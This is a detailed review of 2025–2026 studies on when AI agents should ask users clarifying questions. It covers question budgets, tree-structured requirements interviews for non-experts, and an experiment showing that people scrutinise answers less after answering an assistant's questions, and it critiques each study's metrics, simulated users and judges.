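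The break-even value also changes with the simulated user. In a smaller test on 60 τ-bench tasks, Zhang and colleagues also ran the benchmark's original instructions, under which customers are more forthcoming. A limit of one question lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by 20 points with the reserved customers (from 78.3 to 58.3) and by 2.5 points with the original ones (from 88.3 to 85.8). They don't claim that either kind of customer is more realistic. On research tasks, in which the user remembers between 2 and 20 further clues and reveals them one at a time, limits of one to eight questions reduced the cost by only 15.6% and lowered the score by 3.1 points. This is about 7 points per unit, three to four times the customer-service figure, so a limit that suits customer service could be a poor choice for research.

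### Comparing agents at equal cost

Two agents with the same limit may use different amounts of the user's time, because neither has to reach it. To compare them fairly, Zhang and colleagues match them on the expected amount of time used. They take the two neighbouring limits that lead to slightly less and slightly more time use than the agent under test, and mix them at random so that the average is the same.

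One variant set no limit on questions but told the model to ask sparingly. It earned 47.0 points and used 3.74 units. An operator who applied the limit of three in a random 43% of sessions and no limit in the rest would also use 3.74 units on average, but would earn about 48.2 points, or about 1.2 more. When Zhang and colleagues match within each model and domain, the difference shrinks to 0.8 points, and its confidence interval includes zero.

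The method matters most for memory-guided review, their own addition to the agents. Before an agent sends an optional question, a second call to the same model checks it against a record of everything the user has said and the main findings from the tools. This call can approve, rewrite or block the question. At the same limits, agents with this review had 12.7% lower attention costs and earned 0.8 points less than agents without it. At equal attention cost, the difference in reward was 0.2 points in favour of the review and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the loss came from asking less often and doesn't show that the review makes the agent worse.

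A review without the memory did 0.7 points worse than plain limits at equal cost, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra without the record often asked for a phone number that the customer had already given.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a gate based on the value of information. Like REVOIR, it predicts the user's replies, but it scores a question by how much more certain the answer would make the model. Under the same limits, with three GPT models, the gated agents asked as many questions as the ungated ones but scored 4.6 points lower at equal cost. Among the questions that an earlier version of the gate approved, the model's estimates of their value did not correlate with the judge's scores. This result covers one threshold and one adaptation of the method, so it doesn't refute the rule,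 but it does show how much the rule depends on good estimates.

An agent can score well on the questions it asks and still fail to ask others that matter, as with precision in HiL-Bench. In WebShop, each shopper withholds about seven requirements, and even agents with no limit on questions obtained only 31% of them. The reviewing call made this worse by treating the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. If the page listed waist sizes, it blocked the question about which size the shopper wanted. Memory-guided agents obtained 2.9 percentage points fewer of the hidden requirements than plain agents that asked equally often. A stricter rule for blocking questions raised the reward on WebShop by 5.2 points for three GPT models, but in development it appeared to lower the reward on retail tasks, so Zhang and colleagues used it only for WebShop.

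### How far to trust the cost

A language model sets the charges, so Zhang and colleagues checked them against people in two ways. In one, two annotators compared 80 pairs of questions for readability and 80 for value. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the annotators 90% of the time on each, and the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on readability and 87.5% on value.

A different judge, Grok 4.6, agreed with the annotators on value only 77% of the time with the same instructions. Zhang and colleagues had developed those instructions with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gap doesn't mean Grok is a worse judge in general. But the choice of judge affects one of their findings. Memory-guided review raised the average value of a sample of questions by 3.5 points out of 100 when GPT-5.6 Sol scored them, but by only 0.7 when Grok did, which could be chance.

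GPT-5.6 Sol also favoured the readability of OpenAI models' messages more strongly than the annotators did. This should largely cancel out when we compare two limits for the same model, but it can distort comparisons between models. If we count only questions, the cost ranking reverses in 15 of the 252 comparisons between two models, and 11 of those 15 compare an OpenAI model with another company's model.

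The other check was whether conversations with a higher attention cost are more tiring. Two different annotators read 60 pairs of conversations in which the same model had worked on the same task and asked the same number of questions, so the number of questions could not explain any difference within a pair. Excluding ties, they picked the conversation with the higher attention cost as the more tiring 75% of the time, with a confidence interval from 64.5% to 84.9%.

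The 75% applies to pairs that differed by at least 0.5 units, and closer pairs would presumably be harder to rank. The annotators were also reading someone else's conversation, so they may have found it tiring for different reasons than the customer would have. Nearly all of the agreement came from the avoidability charge, which alone matched the annotators 73.6% of the time. The reading-effort charge alone matched them 57.3% of the time, which is too close to chance to count as support, perhaps partly because the effort scores differed very little within the pairs.

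### Packing several questions into one message

Limiting the number of messages gives the agent an incentive to ask more questions in each one. The reading-effort penalty should discourage this, since the judge is told to give a lower mark to a message that bundles several questions. But the penalty is too small to outweigh the benefit of bundling.

Suppose an agent has three good questions, each with r = 18 and v = 9. Sent separately, they cost 1.2 units each, or 3.6 in total. If the agent puts all three in one message and the judge lowers r to 10, the message costs 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6 units. Even with the worst possible r of 0, it costs 2.1. Merging n questions removes n − 1 units from the count, while the effort charge can rise by at most one unit, so merging never raises the cost unless the judge also gives the combined message a much lower value.

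The agents bundled questions somewhat more under tight limits. The share of optional messages with more than one question rose from 52.5% with no limit to 64.1% with a limit of one, and the number of questions per message rose from about 1.9 to 2.1. But the published savings imply that the average effort charge per message fell slightly, perhaps because the limit also removed most of the agents' suggestions, leaving mainly plain requests for details.

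Bundling several questions into one message did not explain the savings in this experiment. A limit of one question saves 68%, compared with 70% for a limit of one message. But the agents were not trained under these limits, and training a model to minimise the attention cost would reward it for merging questions. Zhang and colleagues counted individual questions only afterwards, from the recorded conversations, and suggest enforcing limits on them in future work.

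Users would also want some questions bundled. A shopper can answer "What size and colour, and what is your price limit?" in one line, and the simulated shopper answers every part. A limit of one message kept 93% of the gain from asking on WebShop, compared with 20% to 35% in the other three domains. This is partly because agents asked only 1.3 questions per WebShop session without a limit. A limit of three raised the attention cost on WebShop by 10%. Since a cap can't make an agent ask more, the increase must come from mentioning the allowance in the instructions, which some models seem to have read as encouragement.

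### Why one budget is not enough

A model's rank can depend on the question limit. In the table of five models above, Grok 4.6 comes last when no questions are allowed and second when each model may ask up to three. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal for web research in *Clarify-Then-Search*. They collected 518 real queries from the search engine Baidu, removed details such as the time or the region, and had each model write one, two or three questions. The models had to ask exactly that many and couldn't stop early, as they could under a limit.

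A simulated user answers only from the original query and replies "unknown" if the query doesn't contain the answer. Another model then uses the answers to rewrite the vague query, and a search agent called WebDancer researches the rewritten query. The score is the weighted share of the facts found from the original query that WebDancer finds again from the rewritten one.

| Model writing the questions | One question | Two questions | Three questions |
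|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.9 | 26.9 | 27.1 |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | 23.5 | 26.4 | 28.3 |

The score is 19.4 without any questions. Of the seven models tested, GPT-5.2 ranks first with one question and sixth with three, while Baidu's ERNIE rises from fourth to first. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model does well with one question by picking out the most important gap, but needs to keep choosing well when it has three.

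Huang and colleagues' data on the answers don't fit this explanation well. With three questions, GPT-5.2 received about 1.25 usable answers per query and ERNIE about 0.85, so GPT-5.2 got more information and still scored lower. ERNIE also simulated the user, rewrote the queries and judged the results, which may have favoured questions phrased the way ERNIE phrases them. When Huang and colleagues rejudged the one-question results with a GPT model, GPT-5.2's lead over ERNIE shrank from 3.0 points to 0.25. ERNIE's 2.0-point lead at three questions could be just as sensitive to the judge. The reversal is still a good reason to test several limits, but weak evidence that ERNIE asks better questions.

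More questions can also lower the score. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) attached a small question-writing model to an agent working on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and varied the limit on the number of questions. The average success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at moderate limits, then levelled off or fell as the limit increased further, most clearly on the airline tasks. They attribute this to redundant exchanges that fill the agent's context and distract it.

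Their curve also shows that testing only a small limit can be misleading. Allowing two questions shortened the sessions from 24.2 steps to 22.1 but did not improve the success rate. An experimenter who tested only that limit would have concluded that questions don't help this agent and missed the clear gain at a limit of 16.

Qwen3-8B is a weak agent, and there were only 50 airline tasks. Each task is worth two percentage points in that domain, so a drop in success at high question limits could come from a few tasks. Given the user's full intent at the start, the same agent succeeded on 18% of tasks on average, less than at the best limits, and its recovery would be roughly 200%. To explain a similar result on the airline tasks, Deng and colleagues suggest that details are easier to use when they arrive one at a time.

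### How often deployed agents ask

All of these experiments use simulated users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, in the coding tool Claude Code and through the company's public API. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code stopped to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on easier ones.

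New users approved each step, while experienced users let Claude Code run and stepped in when something went wrong. The approvals resemble the mandatory confirmations that Zhang and colleagues exempt, so a budget like theirs would not count them. Yet a new user may spend more time on approvals than on answering questions.

Claude Code asks more questions on harder tasks, so a single limit for all tasks would mostly block questions on the hardest ones. An operator could instead set a limit for each kind of task, using the same measurements of reward and demand on the user's attention at several limits.

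## Scalable Interactive Oversight: non-experts answer questions before the work begins

A question budget assumes that the task giver can answer the questions. People who have never commissioned a website may not know what they want from its login page or understand a question about it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (February 2026), by researchers at Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutions, reports a sandwiching experiment that tests a way of questioning such people before a model builds anything.

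The machine-learning conference ICML lists the paper as *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. The abstract there still gives the main finding, a 54% improvement in alignment, meaning how well the result matches what the user wanted.

### From a vague request to a requirements document

Each test case consists of a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", and a hidden document that sets out everything the user wants. The model writes a product requirements document describing what the site should do. The researchers graded this document rather than a finished site because it takes much less work to check and coding errors can't distort the result.

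The model first turns the request into a tree of topics, which always has the same five branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), business rules, and user experience design. Each branch divides into smaller topics, such as payment methods.

The model then works through the smallest topics one at a time. It asks the user to choose between a few options or rank them, and the user also gives a confidence between 0 and 1. Users reply "DontCare" when a topic is outside their concerns, and the model should skip it or try another angle. They reply "DontKnow" when they don't understand the question, and the model should explain it in plainer words.

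After each topic, the model summarises the answers and revises the rest of the tree. For a Spanish-language news site, for example, it asked which readers mattered most and what kind of journalism should come first, then dropped a planned discussion of the news market.

When no topics remain, the model combines the summaries into the document and is instructed not to introduce new features. Another model, Qwen3-235B, then grades the new document against a list of individual requirements that a model extracted from the hidden document. A requirement earns 1 point if the new document mentions it explicitly, 0.5 if the description is insufficient, and 0 if it is missing. The alignment score is the average of these points.

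In the main experiment, DeepSeek-R1 plays the user in place of a human, with a prompt describing an entrepreneur who has good business sense and a high-school understanding of technology.

### Scores for three models

The researchers ran 37 test cases with three models from 2025 and compared the tree with two alternatives. In one, the coding tools Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI wrote the document from the request without asking any questions. In the other, the model questioned the same simulated user in an ordinary conversation.

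| Model | Asked nothing | Free-form questions | Tree of questions | Tree against free-form | Tree against asking nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 | +33% | +39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 | +9% | +4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 | +54% | +19% |

The 54% is the relative gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro over free-form questioning, which had the lowest score in the table. The gain over Gemini CLI, which asked no questions, is 19%.

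For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tree scored only 0.021 higher than Claude Code did without asking questions. Most of the gain comes from the product overview, which rose from 0.632 to 0.706, while the score for user experience design fell slightly. With 37 cases, a gain this small could be due to chance. If the difference between the two methods had a standard deviation of 0.15 across cases, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.025.

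The experiment has no full-information condition, in which the model would receive the hidden document and only have to rewrite it. Such a run would presumably score close to 1, which would put the tree's recovery at 36% for GPT-5, 17% for Gemini and 5% for Claude. The researchers call the documents expert-level, but they didn't have an expert write one for comparison, and even the best score misses about a third of the points.

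The published totals also conflict with the scores for the document's five sections. Five of the nine totals are within 0.003 of the plain average of their section scores, but the three free-form totals and Gemini's total with the tree are not. With GPT-5, the tree beat free-form questioning by 0.077 to 0.128 in each section but by 0.167 overall, which is impossible if both totals weight the sections the same way.

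If we average the sections, free-form questioning scores 0.569 with GPT-5, 0.555 with Claude and 0.403 with Gemini, and the tree scores 0.528 with Gemini. The tree's headline gain over free-form questioning, achieved with Gemini, then shrinks from 54% to 31%, and its gain with GPT-5 shrinks from 33% to 18%. The three methods still rank in the same order for every model.

### Why free-form questions can do worse than none

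Claude and Gemini scored lower when they asked free-form questions than when they asked none. The user's answers are very unlikely to have made the request less clear, so the drop probably came from how the models conducted the interview and turned it into a document.

With both models, free-form questioning scored higher than the coding tool on the product overview and lower on the other four sections. The conversations may have focused on the site's general purpose, and the documents may then have covered only what came up. The coding tool, given only the request, fills every section with features that such sites usually have. This helps its score because the marking counts the listed requirements a document contains and subtracts nothing for features the user never wanted.

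The simulated user may also have put the free-form interviews at a disadvantage. Its instructions allow only a direct answer, "DontCare" or "DontKnow", with no added explanation. This suits multiple-choice questions, but if an interviewer says "Tell me about your customers", a real shop owner might talk for several minutes, while the simulated one should give a short reply.

Even leading models also do far worse when users supply details over several turns instead of in one message, according to *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026). *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) cites a loss of about 30% and attributes it to models misjudging what the user means, rather than to a lack of skill at conversation. Rewriting the user's messages to match the real goal recovered much of the loss. The tree may help in a similar way, since the document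 writer works from a summary of each topic. However, those studies compare the same information in two forms. Here the interviewer knew more than the coding tool and still scored lower, so to explain this, the harm from the conversation would have to outweigh the value of the answers.

Models also tend to ask poor questions when they have no plan. In *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven models interviewed a simulated client about 101 websites. The best model drew out only 32% of the hidden requirements, and the models found almost none of those about visual style. The same group then built an interviewer that follows a tree of topics. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this interviewer drew out up to 33% more of the hidden requirements than earlier methods on the same 101 websites. This independently supports planning the questions as a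 tree.

The researchers' own breakdown, run with GPT-5 on the first two sections, also favours the tree. Closed questions without the tree raised the score for core functions by 4.7% over free-form questioning, and adding the tree raised it by 11.7%. Some human evidence also supports closed questions. In *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), people helping a tool work out which program they wanted answered multiple-choice questions 38% more accurately than questions about a program's inputs and outputs, in about the same time. However, the input-output questions often required typing out whole tables, which is harder than describing a website.

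Requiring questions can also lower newer models' scores. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark of computer tasks, required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question. Its completion score fell from 0.582 to 0.549 on 152 information tasks for users with assigned personas, and from 0.583 to 0.472 on 36 tasks that required an action. The confidence intervals for both drops reach zero, and the score rose slightly on another 38 tasks. In *InteractComp* (2025), which tested searches with ambiguous queries, GPT-5's accuracy doubled from 20% to 40% when it had to ask eight questions. These queries are hard to answer by guessing, while a model can guess many of a website's requirements.

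The researchers could distinguish between the explanations with a cheap additional run in which Claude Code writes the document from the original request and the record of a free-form interview. If the document scored above 0.597, the answers were useful and the loss came from how the model wrote the document. If it scored no higher, the interview had produced too little information.

### One non-expert and the finished websites

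The human evidence comes from one non-expert, who worked with GPT-5 on ten cases. The researchers supplied the requirements, so the person was not expressing their own wishes. After every three topics, the researchers generated a document from the answers so far, and these documents scored higher as the interview went on. The person reported that the method allowed detailed and in-depth control. But the researchers didn't test free-form questions with this person, so the rise in scores shows only that more answers led to a better document.

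One of these interviews was about a tool that monitors how fast a website loads. The model's first message contained three questions, each with several options, including one about the time to the first byte. The person replied "Don't understand." The model then simplified the questions and marked an option in each as recommended. The person took the recommendation on two questions and chose global coverage on the third, so the model made two of the three decisions itself.

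The researchers show nine requirements for this case, and the document earned 5.5 of 9 points. It left out a programming interface and a command-line tool for technical staff, and a person who doesn't know what a first byte is would be unlikely to ask for either.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 build complete sites from the documents. The same model gave a score of 0.338 to the baseline sites, built from documents written without questions, and 0.656 to the sites built from the tree's documents. Human judges also preferred the tree's sites. They gave the baseline 0.453, well above the model's score, perhaps because they scored only the sites that could run.

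In Claude's scoring, the tree's advantage is larger on finished sites (0.32) than on the documents of any of the three models (at most 0.19). A more detailed document may lead the builder to include more of the listed features. But Claude was scoring sites it had built itself, and the human scores suggest that it judged the baseline sites harshly.

### The answers and the marks come from one document

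DeepSeek-R1 answers with the whole hidden document in its prompt, and the scoring key comes from the same document. As in HiL-Bench, an answer that agrees with the key can't lower the model's score, whereas a real client may change her mind.

In Ambig-SWE, the simulated user sometimes explained the cause of the bug. Closed questions limit this problem because a user who can only pick an option can't write part of the solution. However, under its prompt, the simulated user must assume that the document contains everything it cares about and reply "DontCare" to anything else. The model can therefore infer from each "DontCare" that a topic is probably not on the scoring key.

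The tree also helps the model regardless of the answers it gets, because its five branches are the five sections of the hidden document, and the marking follows the same sections. A model that plans its interview this way is sure to cover every part of the key. The researchers could measure this advantage by giving the coding tools the outline, still without any answers, and asking them to fill in each section.

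The hidden documents describe existing websites rather than what someone wanted from a new one. The researchers collected the interface elements of live sites, had a model search for further public information, and had a model write the document and then a plausible first request. In one case the request is for a site where people without technical skills can find website templates. The hidden document describes a WordPress business with more than 300 templates and a named plugin for importing them. Interviewing a person who had only the first idea could not have produced those details. The sites are also public, so a model may recognise one from the request and reproduce its features without asking about them.

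The marking does not penalize unwanted additions. In an example that the researchers present as a success, the user names Alipay as the preferred payment method, and the final document lists Alipay, WeChat Pay, credit cards, Apple Pay and payment on delivery. This may be good advice, but a shop owner who wanted only one method would have to pay for building and maintaining five. To capture this, the score would need a precision measure like the one in HiL-Bench, which here would be the share of the document's features that the user wanted.

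### How the researchers checked the simulated user and the judge

The researchers checked the simulated user on 272 questions. For each one, they gave human annotators the hidden document and an unfinished interview and asked them to answer the next question. The annotators agreed with each other 72.2% of the time. The researchers treated the agreed answers as correct, and DeepSeek-R1 matched them 67.7% of the time.

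These two percentages look close, but the second covers only the questions on which people agreed, which are presumably easier. Even on those, the simulated user gave a different answer about a third of the time. The figures also include chance agreement, which is common when there are only a few options. Jin and colleagues checked the simulated client in ReqElicitGym on 33 real interviews using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, and got 0.73. Since the annotators had the hidden document, the check shows whether DeepSeek-R1 reads the document as people do, but not how non-experts without such a document would answer.

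GPT-5 and the Claude models could not simulate the user, because they never replied "DontCare" or "DontKnow". The choice of simulator may therefore affect the scores greatly. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that success rates on customer-service tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. In this experiment, a different simulator would change the scores of the two questioning methods but not those of the coding tools, which had no user to talk to. A 9-point shift could erase the tree's advantage over Gemini CLI.

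Simulated users are also easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. Ordinary checks may also miss a simulated user's bias towards one method. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), three sets of checks all failed to detect that a simulated user favoured one agent, even though this changed the agents' scores and ranks.

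To check the judge, the researchers had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B mark the same 80 evaluation tasks. Each pair of models agreed 87% to 90% of the time, so the marks depend little on which model gives them, though the three models could share a weakness, such as leniency towards long documents. Human annotators reviewed the lists of requirements, not the marks, and judged only 0.5% of the requirements unreasonable. Neither check compares the judge's marks on the documents with a person's. Jin and colleagues did compare their judge's marks with experts' and found a kappa of 0.72.

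### A training reward that penalises "DontCare"

The researchers also used the user's replies to train the interviewer. For each topic, the reward is

user reward = −(number of "DontCare" replies) / (number of turns)

If the shop owner answers five questions about payments on her new site and doesn't care about two of them, the reward is −0.4. A "DontKnow" answer carries no penalty. The researchers first trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on 700 examples. They then applied reinforcement learning on the first two sections of the document, using either this penalty alone or the penalty plus two rewards from the marking. The first reward is one point when a topic's summary improves the coverage of the hidden requirements, and the second is half the final alignment score.

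| Training | Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the document | GPT-5 writes the document |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.532 | 0.616 |
| "DontCare" penalty | 0.536 | 0.629 |
| Penalty and both marking rewards | 0.559 | 0.659 |

The researchers conclude that feedback from non-experts is enough to improve a stronger model. But the penalty alone added only 0.004 with Gemini and 0.013 with GPT-5. On the three sections left out of training, the average with Gemini fell from 0.500 to 0.487.

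The feedback also differs from a real non-expert's. The simulated user says "DontCare" when a topic is missing from the hidden document, so the penalty steers the model towards topics on the scoring key. A real person might say it out of boredom, or about something she has never considered but will care about later.

The number of turns fell during training, both in total and per topic, which the researchers interpret as greater efficiency. However, the penalty may favour short interviews. A model that asks one safe question about a topic and moves on scores zero, the best possible result, whatever it failed to find out. Still, fewer turns do not necessarily make the result worse. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), which includes 38 simulated consultations, the success of 13 models had almost no correlation with the number of rounds (r = 0.07) but a strong correlation with a rating of how well they chose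 and ordered their questions (r = 0.87). In *Asking What Matters*, success levelled off as models asked more questions, and the share of questions the user could answer fell. A penalty for "DontKnow" would address the fall in answerable questions.

The turn count also understates the user's effort, since the message about loading speed contained three questions but counted as one turn. The researchers did not compare the time or effort of answering across the methods. If the tree for the shop owner's site has 20 topics with two questions each, and she takes half a minute per answer, the interview takes 20 minutes. Compared with asking nothing, it would raise the score by 19 points out of 100 with GPT-5 and by two with Claude. She might do better to spend the 20 minutes correcting the document that Claude Code wrote without asking questions, but the experiment did not test this.

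## A controlled experiment: people check answers less after being asked questions

Correcting a finished answer only works if the task giver reads it closely enough to find what is wrong. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answering a model's questions beforehand changes how closely people read the result. The experiment is also relevant to the GDPval sum for working time, which assumes that review time stays the same when the model may ask questions.

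### Two questions, three decisions and a planted fault

The study recruited 180 participants through the online panel Prolific. Each made three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, from a pool of six that included buying a car, renting an apartment and choosing a smart lock. A written brief listing the requirements stayed on the screen throughout. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a requirement that the answer had to meet with a preference that the brief left open. For example, one part of the smart lock decision required installation within one week but left open whether the buyer would fit the lock or pay somebody to do it.

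Half the participants received an answer straight away. The other half first answered two questions, each with two options, about two of the three parts. The answers were about 200 words long, with one paragraph for each part. Zheng and colleagues had prepared and checked all the paragraphs in advance, so the quality of the work could not differ between the groups. If a participant had stated a preference, the paragraph followed it. Otherwise the software picked one of the two options at random.

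One of the three answers met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. For example, a participant who wanted to fit the lock might read a paragraph that recommended doing so but mentioned a mounting bracket that takes two weeks to arrive. Anyone who compared the paragraph with the brief could see the fault. Zheng and colleagues chose this kind of fault after a pilot with 21 people, in which six spotted a broken requirement and one spotted a factual error. In the question group, one faulty answer broke a requirement in a part that a question had covered, and the other broke one in the part that no question covered.

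After reading an answer, participants either marked the paragraphs they wanted changed or accepted the whole answer as it stood.

### What changed and what did not

| Measure | No questions | Two questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | 0.003 |
| Time on the page where they gave their verdict | 81 seconds | 60 seconds | 0.024 |
| Correct answers accepted | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
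| Faulty answers accepted | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Answers for which they opened a source | 46% | 37% | 0.22 |
| Faulty answers where they named the fault in writing | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Faulty answers where they later said they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% | 0.075 |

Participants who had answered questions spent about a third less time reviewing the answer. The reduction was 23% in the statistical model, which allows for differences between people and scenarios. They also reviewed correct answers faster, in 53 seconds against 76, so the difference did not come only from the time the other group spent writing up faults. These times exclude the time spent answering the questions.

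The last three differences in the table are not significant. People in the question group named and noticed fewer faults, which fits their higher acceptance, but the experiment was too small to establish that questions made people overlook faults. Accepting a fault doesn't always mean overlooking it, since participants kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the problem. The p-values for acceptance are only moderately small, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment.

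The two groups rated their trust in the assistant about equally. However, the question group felt that the assistant understood their requirements better (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and saw less need to double-check its answers (5.1 against 5.7). The questions seem to have made the task feel settled without much changing people's opinion of the assistant.

Participants in the question group accepted 60% of the answers with a fault in a part that a question had covered, compared with 43% of the answers with a fault elsewhere. They named the fault in 23% of the first kind and 37% of the second. Both differences are significant. The group without questions accepted 39% of faulty answers, which is close to 43%, so nearly all the extra acceptance in the question group concerned subjects the assistant had asked about.

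For the shop owner, this would mean that she risks missing errors connected to her own reply. Suppose the model asks whether refunded orders count, she says no, and the model subtracts their value from the total but still divides by all 100 orders. It reports £36 instead of £40 and adds that it has left out the refunds. She sees that the answer mentions her instruction and may not check further. Zheng and colleagues tested broken requirements, not calculation errors, so it is a guess that the same would happen with a sum like this.

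### Ability to judge and standard of acceptance

A judge can accept more answers for two quite different reasons. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates them. Sensitivity is how well the judge tells sound work from faulty work. The threshold, or standard of acceptance, is how much doubt the judge tolerates before rejecting. Both follow from the two acceptance rates:

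sensitivity = z(correct accepted) − z(faulty accepted)

threshold = −½ × [z(correct accepted) + z(faulty accepted)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A threshold of 0 means no leaning either way, and a negative threshold means a leaning towards acceptance.

For the rates in *Is That Clear?*, the formulas give a sensitivity of 0.28 + 0.28 = 0.56 without questions and 0.71 − 0.05 = 0.66 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The threshold fell from 0 to −0.38. These values are rough because the calculation treats each group as one judge, but it is clear enough that participants who had answered questions were about as good as the others at telling correct answers from faulty ones, and more willing to accept both.

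*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a similar result for AI recommendations. People who received recommendations needed less evidence before deciding, but overall accuracy was about the same with and without recommendations, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change.

### How much of a gain comes from the judge

The change matters most when the person who answered the questions also marks the work. Suppose a model gets 50% of its tasks right without questions and 60% with them, and judges accept correct and faulty work at the rates Zheng and colleagues measured. The table gives the results for 100 tasks. Its middle column shows what would have happened if the questions had improved the work without changing the judge's standard.

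| | No questions | Questions, standard unchanged | Questions, standard as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers produced | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Correct answers accepted | 30.5 | 36.6 | 45.6 |
| Faulty answers accepted | 19.5 | 15.6 | 20.8 |
| All answers accepted | 50.0 | 52.2 | 66.4 |

Acceptance rises by about 16 points, from 50% to 66%. If the judge's standard had not changed, acceptance would have reached only 52%, so about 14 of the 16 points come from the judge applying a lower standard. The number of faulty answers accepted rises slightly, from 19.5 to 20.8, even though the model produces ten fewer of them. At these acceptance rates, questions would have to raise the share of correct answers above 62.5% for fewer faulty answers to be accepted than without questions.

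A more lenient judge can make better decisions. In the example, the judge accepts nine more correct answers and 5.2 more faulty ones under the new standard. This is an improvement if accepting a faulty answer is less than about 1.7 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the general point that leaning towards an AI's advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person and can harm them when it is less accurate. Whether or not the new standard suits the task, the 66% and the 50% are not comparable as measures of the model's work, because the standard changed.

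Most of the benchmarks described so far avoid this problem because they grade the work with a test suite, an answer key or a model that took no part in the conversation. The problem arises in studies that let users ask for what they want and then record how often those users are satisfied.

### Some of the extra acceptance was deserved

In *Is That Clear?*, participants who were asked questions read answers that suited them better. Two of the three paragraphs followed their stated preferences and the third matched by chance, while all three matched only by chance for participants who weren't asked. Each part had two options, so an answer fitted all three preferences about half the time in the question group and one time in eight in the other group, assuming every participant had a preference on every point.

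A person who wanted to fit the lock themselves but was advised to hire someone had good reason to ask for a change, though the answer broke no requirement. The written requests show that people did ask for such changes. Requests based on preference fell from 19% of answers without clarifying questions to 11% with them. For correct answers alone, the published percentages imply a fall from about a fifth to about a tenth, which could account for up to ten of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance of correct answers rose.

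Better fit may also explain part of the rise in acceptance of faulty answers. Someone in the group without questions might overlook the late bracket and still reject the paragraph for recommending the wrong kind of installation. The same person in the question group would overlook the bracket and accept the paragraph. Acceptance of faulty answers would then rise even though people checked just as carefully. Undeserved leniency therefore accounts for at most 14 points in the worked example.

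The comparison within the question group has a similar weakness. Answers with a fault near a question fitted people's preferences as well overall as answers with a fault elsewhere, which makes the 60% and the 43% easier to compare. However, the faulty paragraph always matched the stated preference when it was near a question, and matched it only by chance when it was elsewhere. People may check a paragraph more closely when it recommends an option they didn't want.

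Zheng and colleagues discuss both explanations. People may feel that a matter is settled once a question has been asked and answered, as they would in a conversation, and a paragraph written to their own preference may look well considered to them. Zheng and colleagues think both effects were at work but say they cannot separate them with their data. Familiarity may also have shortened the review, since people who had already considered two of the parts had less to take in.

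### Four groups instead of two

An experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying whether the assistant asks questions and whether its answer follows the person's preferences. The next table uses the observed 39% and 52% to show how often people in each group would accept faulty answers under two extreme assumptions.

| Group | If being asked causes the leniency | If the matching answer causes it |
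|---|---|---|
| Asked, preferences followed | 52% | 52% |
| Asked, preferences left to chance | 52% | 39% |
| Not asked, preferences followed | 39% | 52% |
| Not asked, preferences left to chance | 39% | 39% |

Zheng and colleagues ran the top and bottom rows. The middle rows are harder to set up. For the assistant to follow people's preferences without asking, the experimenter has to learn them some other way, for instance from a questionnaire a week earlier that does not mention an assistant. Assigning preferences in the brief would be simpler, but people may care less about those than about their own.

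An assistant that asks a question and then ignores the reply would annoy people, and they might reject its answers for that reason alone. It would be better for the assistant in this group to ask something that cannot affect the recommendation, such as how soon the participant hopes to decide, so that the exchange still takes place but nobody sees a reply ignored.

The experimenter should report correct and faulty answers separately. People are right to accept more correct answers when those answers follow their preferences, but accepting more answers that break a requirement is a mistake whatever the cause. A system designer would still want to know the cause. If the exchange itself makes people lenient, they would be lenient after any question, including a useless one.

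*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is a precedent for the four-group layout. It divided 248 people by whether they could edit an AI agent's plan and whether they could intervene while the agent carried it out. Involvement in planning did not help people trust good plans and distrust bad ones. On the three tasks where the agent's plan had flaws, the average score for well-placed trust was 0.27 or lower in every group, on a scale from 0 to 1. Involvement also made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence, whereas the questions in *Is That Clear?*, which people answered by picking one of two options, raised confidence and did not add to the mental demand of judging the answer.

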